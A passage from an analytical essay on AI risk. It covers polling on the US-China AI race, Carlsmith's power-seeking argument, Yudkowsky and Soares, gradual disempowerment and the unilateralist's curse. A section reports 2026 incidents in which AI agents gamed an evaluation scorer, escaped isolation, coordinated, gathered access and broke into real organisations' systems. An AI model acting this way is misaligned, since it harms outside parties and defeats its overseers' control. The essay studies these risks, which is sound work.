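Opinion can move the other way when people are offered a third option. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,040 Americans whether the United States should restrain every country's development of powerful AI or try to outpace China. According to TIME, 50% chose restraint for everyone and 23% chose outpacing China. The restraint option avoids the hard part of the dilemma by assuming the United States could make China comply. In a 2023 survey of 1,118 people, the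 institute had also worded the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does in five different ways. A majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

Most Americans still want their country to lead. In the Gallup survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total, 77%, is almost the same as Gallup's.

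Polls that ask only about American leadership in AI can make the public seem to support a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes the public and government policy as aligned, at least for now. Change Research also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. But when it asked voters to choose between keeping the lead and having stricter rules, most chose the rules. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

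Many Americans may also misunderstand what they would be giving up by accepting stricter AI rules. Pew found that 36% think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is, although most estimates put American models more than half a year ahead. Someone who believes China already leads may see little to lose in stricter rules, but might also demand faster development after learning what a Chinese lead could mean for the army.

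These results count against one version of the geopolitical account, in which elected leaders race because frightened voters demand it. Many voters wrongly believe that China is ahead, as many wrongly believed the Soviet Union was during the "missile gap", yet most still prefer caution. The pressure for speed in Washington therefore probably comes mainly from officials and companies. Public opinion may not restrain them much, since people can dislike a policy without changing their vote over it.

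Chinese opinion matters just as much to whether both countries could slow down. In Edelman's 2025 trust survey, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. But people can trust a technology and still want it developed slowly, and Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese AI experts on what the risks are and how best to address them. The paper predicts many contradictory answers but some unexpected agreement, which could help negotiators decide when it would be safe to continue development.

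### Whom people trust with AI

Americans have little confidence in how businesses and politicians handle AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

Here too, the answers depend on the options offered. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Testing by independent experts was the most popular, with 72% support, while 54% wanted the government to write the rules, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared ones, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own.

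The low figure for the president could reflect fear of giving one person too much power, dislike of Trump, or a feeling that regulation is the job of Congress. Distrust of companies is just as hard to interpret, since some people may think the owners care only about money and others that they want to rule. A pollster could learn more by asking people what they expect a company, a government or a single leader to do with very powerful AI, and why.

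## Catastrophes that need none of the three motives

A developer with good intentions, no rivals and plenty of time could still build an AI system that escaped its control. None of the three accounts covers this case, because each traces a catastrophe to something people want, whether security, profit or power. In the invented case of two states, a 2% chance of disaster remained with every motive removed. Nobody knows the real figure, and researchers' estimates range from negligible to nearly 100%.

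### The argument from misalignment

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help them | 65% |
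| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

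Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

AI might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, as Rendall and colleagues noted. Even a system built to cure a disease would make no progress if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up, because a power-seeking AI could also try to outwit the people working to contain it.

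None of these premises requires a race. Even a charity would want AI that can do the work of the best scientists, which satisfies the second premise. Competition matters more to the fourth, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to deploy a system it doesn't understand. If a patient developer without rivals lowered the fourth premise's probability from 65% to 20%, the total probability of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to 1.6%, leaving nearly a third of the risk.

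The main objection to Carlsmith is that too many of these steps could fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that power can be useful for many goals without every capable AI seeking it. They add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the next. For example, an AI system might do enormous damage, but people might then shut it down and recover. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI researcher Nate Soares). Because informed people can disagree this much when using the method, it is more useful for finding where they disagree than for measuring the danger.

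Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem of misalignment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the goals off the result.
2. A system trained in this way ends up with goals that differ from the ones its developers had in mind.
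3. A superintelligence could pursue almost any such goal better by using the matter and energy that people need to live.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so their methods have to work the first time on a system that can.

The "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes careful developers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, rivalry, profit and ambition affect only who builds the fatal system and how soon, at least while developers rely on today's methods.

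They support the second step by comparing training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and once they were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. The usual objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their approach. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, though he also finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering.

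Critics also doubt the fifth step. If AI improves gradually, each new system will be only a little more capable than one developers have already studied, so developers will get many tries. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system too weak to take over has every reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. This dispute depends largely on whether tests reveal how a system will act when the consequences are real.

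### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 bear on that question. They involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most happened during cybersecurity tests in which an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July, which AI agents carried out without any person telling them to. OpenAI was running many agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

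The agents seem to have been trying to pass an impossible test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. Many agents already had the secret they needed but concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the secret, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

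Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. It requires no wish for power. Still, OpenAI reports that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the whole group. This looks like a small example of the power-seeking Carlsmith describes. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack went ahead.

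Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also broken into real systems during testing.

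Misconfiguration explains only part of this. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. OpenAI's agents, however, broke out of a closed environment. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and their recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

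Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself during its incident, but it usually continued when the researchers reran that incident, so the original outcome may have been luck.

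The evidence about haste is less direct. Anthropic has traced much misaligned behaviour to flawed training tasks, especially ones that a model can complete only by cheating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks "faster than our systems could vet them". It stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. To see what such flaws can do, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic only suspects that flawed training contributed to the real incidents.

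OpenAI describes precautions it already had and did not use, though it does not say that it was in a hurry. It had not applied the safeguards on its public products to these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software used for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in July did not know what those signs meant. A company without competitors could make all these mistakes, though it would have more time to notice them.

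Anthropic also took a long time to notice its mistakes. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, criticised the company for not noticing an April incident for roughly three months. The company did not notice the January incident for about seven months.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies responsible. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the records, and gave OpenAI the right to remove confidential information. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The incidents weaken one objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. But they also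 support Yudkowsky and Soares's critics, because the systems involved were too weak to prevent people from studying and correcting the failures.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system escapes or attacks anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but so does the need for human labour. If AI replaces that labour, people could lose their influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

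In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn money by working. If workers' share of income fell to 6% and governments did not make up the difference, businesses would have much less reason to serve people who live on wages. In a mild version, people remain comfortable but lose their say over the economy's direction. In a severe one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford necessities.

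Governments might change for a similar reason. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' work and goodwill less, so it has less reason to listen to them. AI might also produce much of the news, art and companionship that shapes people's opinions, which would make it harder for them to organise a response. Businesses that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and culture. If people could never reverse these changes, they would have permanently lost control, even if nobody had died.

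Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the argument. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say, as it predicts. Norway also has a lot of oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. Citizens who secure their rights before the money arrives may be able to keep them. But Norway still depends on human workers for most of what it does, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

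Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still needed for important jobs, they would keep much of their influence.

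Gradual disempowerment overlaps with the three accounts, although it requires no arms race, reckless AI company or tyrant. Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on competition to explain it. They expect businesses and officials who keep humans in charge to lose out to those who do not.

Suppose a business with human staff can make a product for $100, while one run by AI can make it for $60. In a competitive market the price falls towards $60, and the business with human staff closes. A monopolist that charges $120 can keep its staff and still earn $20 per product, but if it wants the highest profit it will replace them and earn $60. Even a charitable hospital might replace its doctors if AI made fewer mistakes, and its patients would probably be glad.

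So competition drives most of the process. The corporate account mainly concerns the firms that build AI, but here the pressure falls on every employer and government. Without competition, people could still hand over one decision after another for good reasons, because AI is useful. However, they would do so at their own pace and could stop when they noticed what they were losing.

### The least cautious of many

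Honest mistakes become more dangerous when many people can act independently. Suppose ten developers could each release a powerful system that would in fact cause a catastrophe. All ten mean well, none is racing, and each would release it only if convinced that it was safe. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

One developer can release a dangerous AI system by mistake even if nine others correctly hold it back. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of fifty will make it is 92%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, who is also the most likely to be wrong when the system is dangerous.

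The calculation assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and if they were always wrong together, the chance would be only 5%. Real developers share many methods but also have private information, so the true figure is probably in between.

Requiring a second developer to agree before anyone proceeds would lower the chance from 40% to about 9%. Requiring all ten to agree would reduce it to almost nothing, but if the system were safe and each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 40% chance that somebody blocked it. That risk might be too high for a useful medicine, but many people would accept it for a system that could permanently end human control.

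The curse can occur without competition, but competition makes it worse. A developer who expects someone else to release the system anyway has less reason to keep checking. A developer who fears losing a market or a war also has a reason to believe encouraging test results.

### Why motives still matter

Defenders of the three accounts can accept all this and still argue that motives decide how much time and effort go into preventing these failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) takes roughly this view. It sorts the causes of AI risk into misuse, misalignment and effects on whole social systems, and treats races and corporate indifference as making all three more likely.

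The strength of this reply depends on how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it takes less than two years of work, a 50% chance that it takes between two and twenty, and a 20% chance that it takes longer or is impossible. Developers in a race who allow two years would fail 70% of the time, while a patient developer who allows twenty would fail 20% of the time, so haste accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points of risk. If the work were certain to take six months, or certain to be impossible, patience would make no difference to anyone determined to build the system.

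Safety takes effort as well as time. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. A company afraid of losing customers will find such a shift harder to make, and a government afraid of losing a war may not allow it. The pauses after the summer's incidents show that companies can make time for safety when they have a strong enough reason.

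This reply gives the three accounts a large role but leaves them incomplete. The patient developer in the example still fails one time in five unless it decides not to build the system, and to decide that, it has to know the system is unsafe. Anthropic's checks before release missed serious misalignment in systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so a developer could wait twenty years, see nothing wrong, and still release its system too early.
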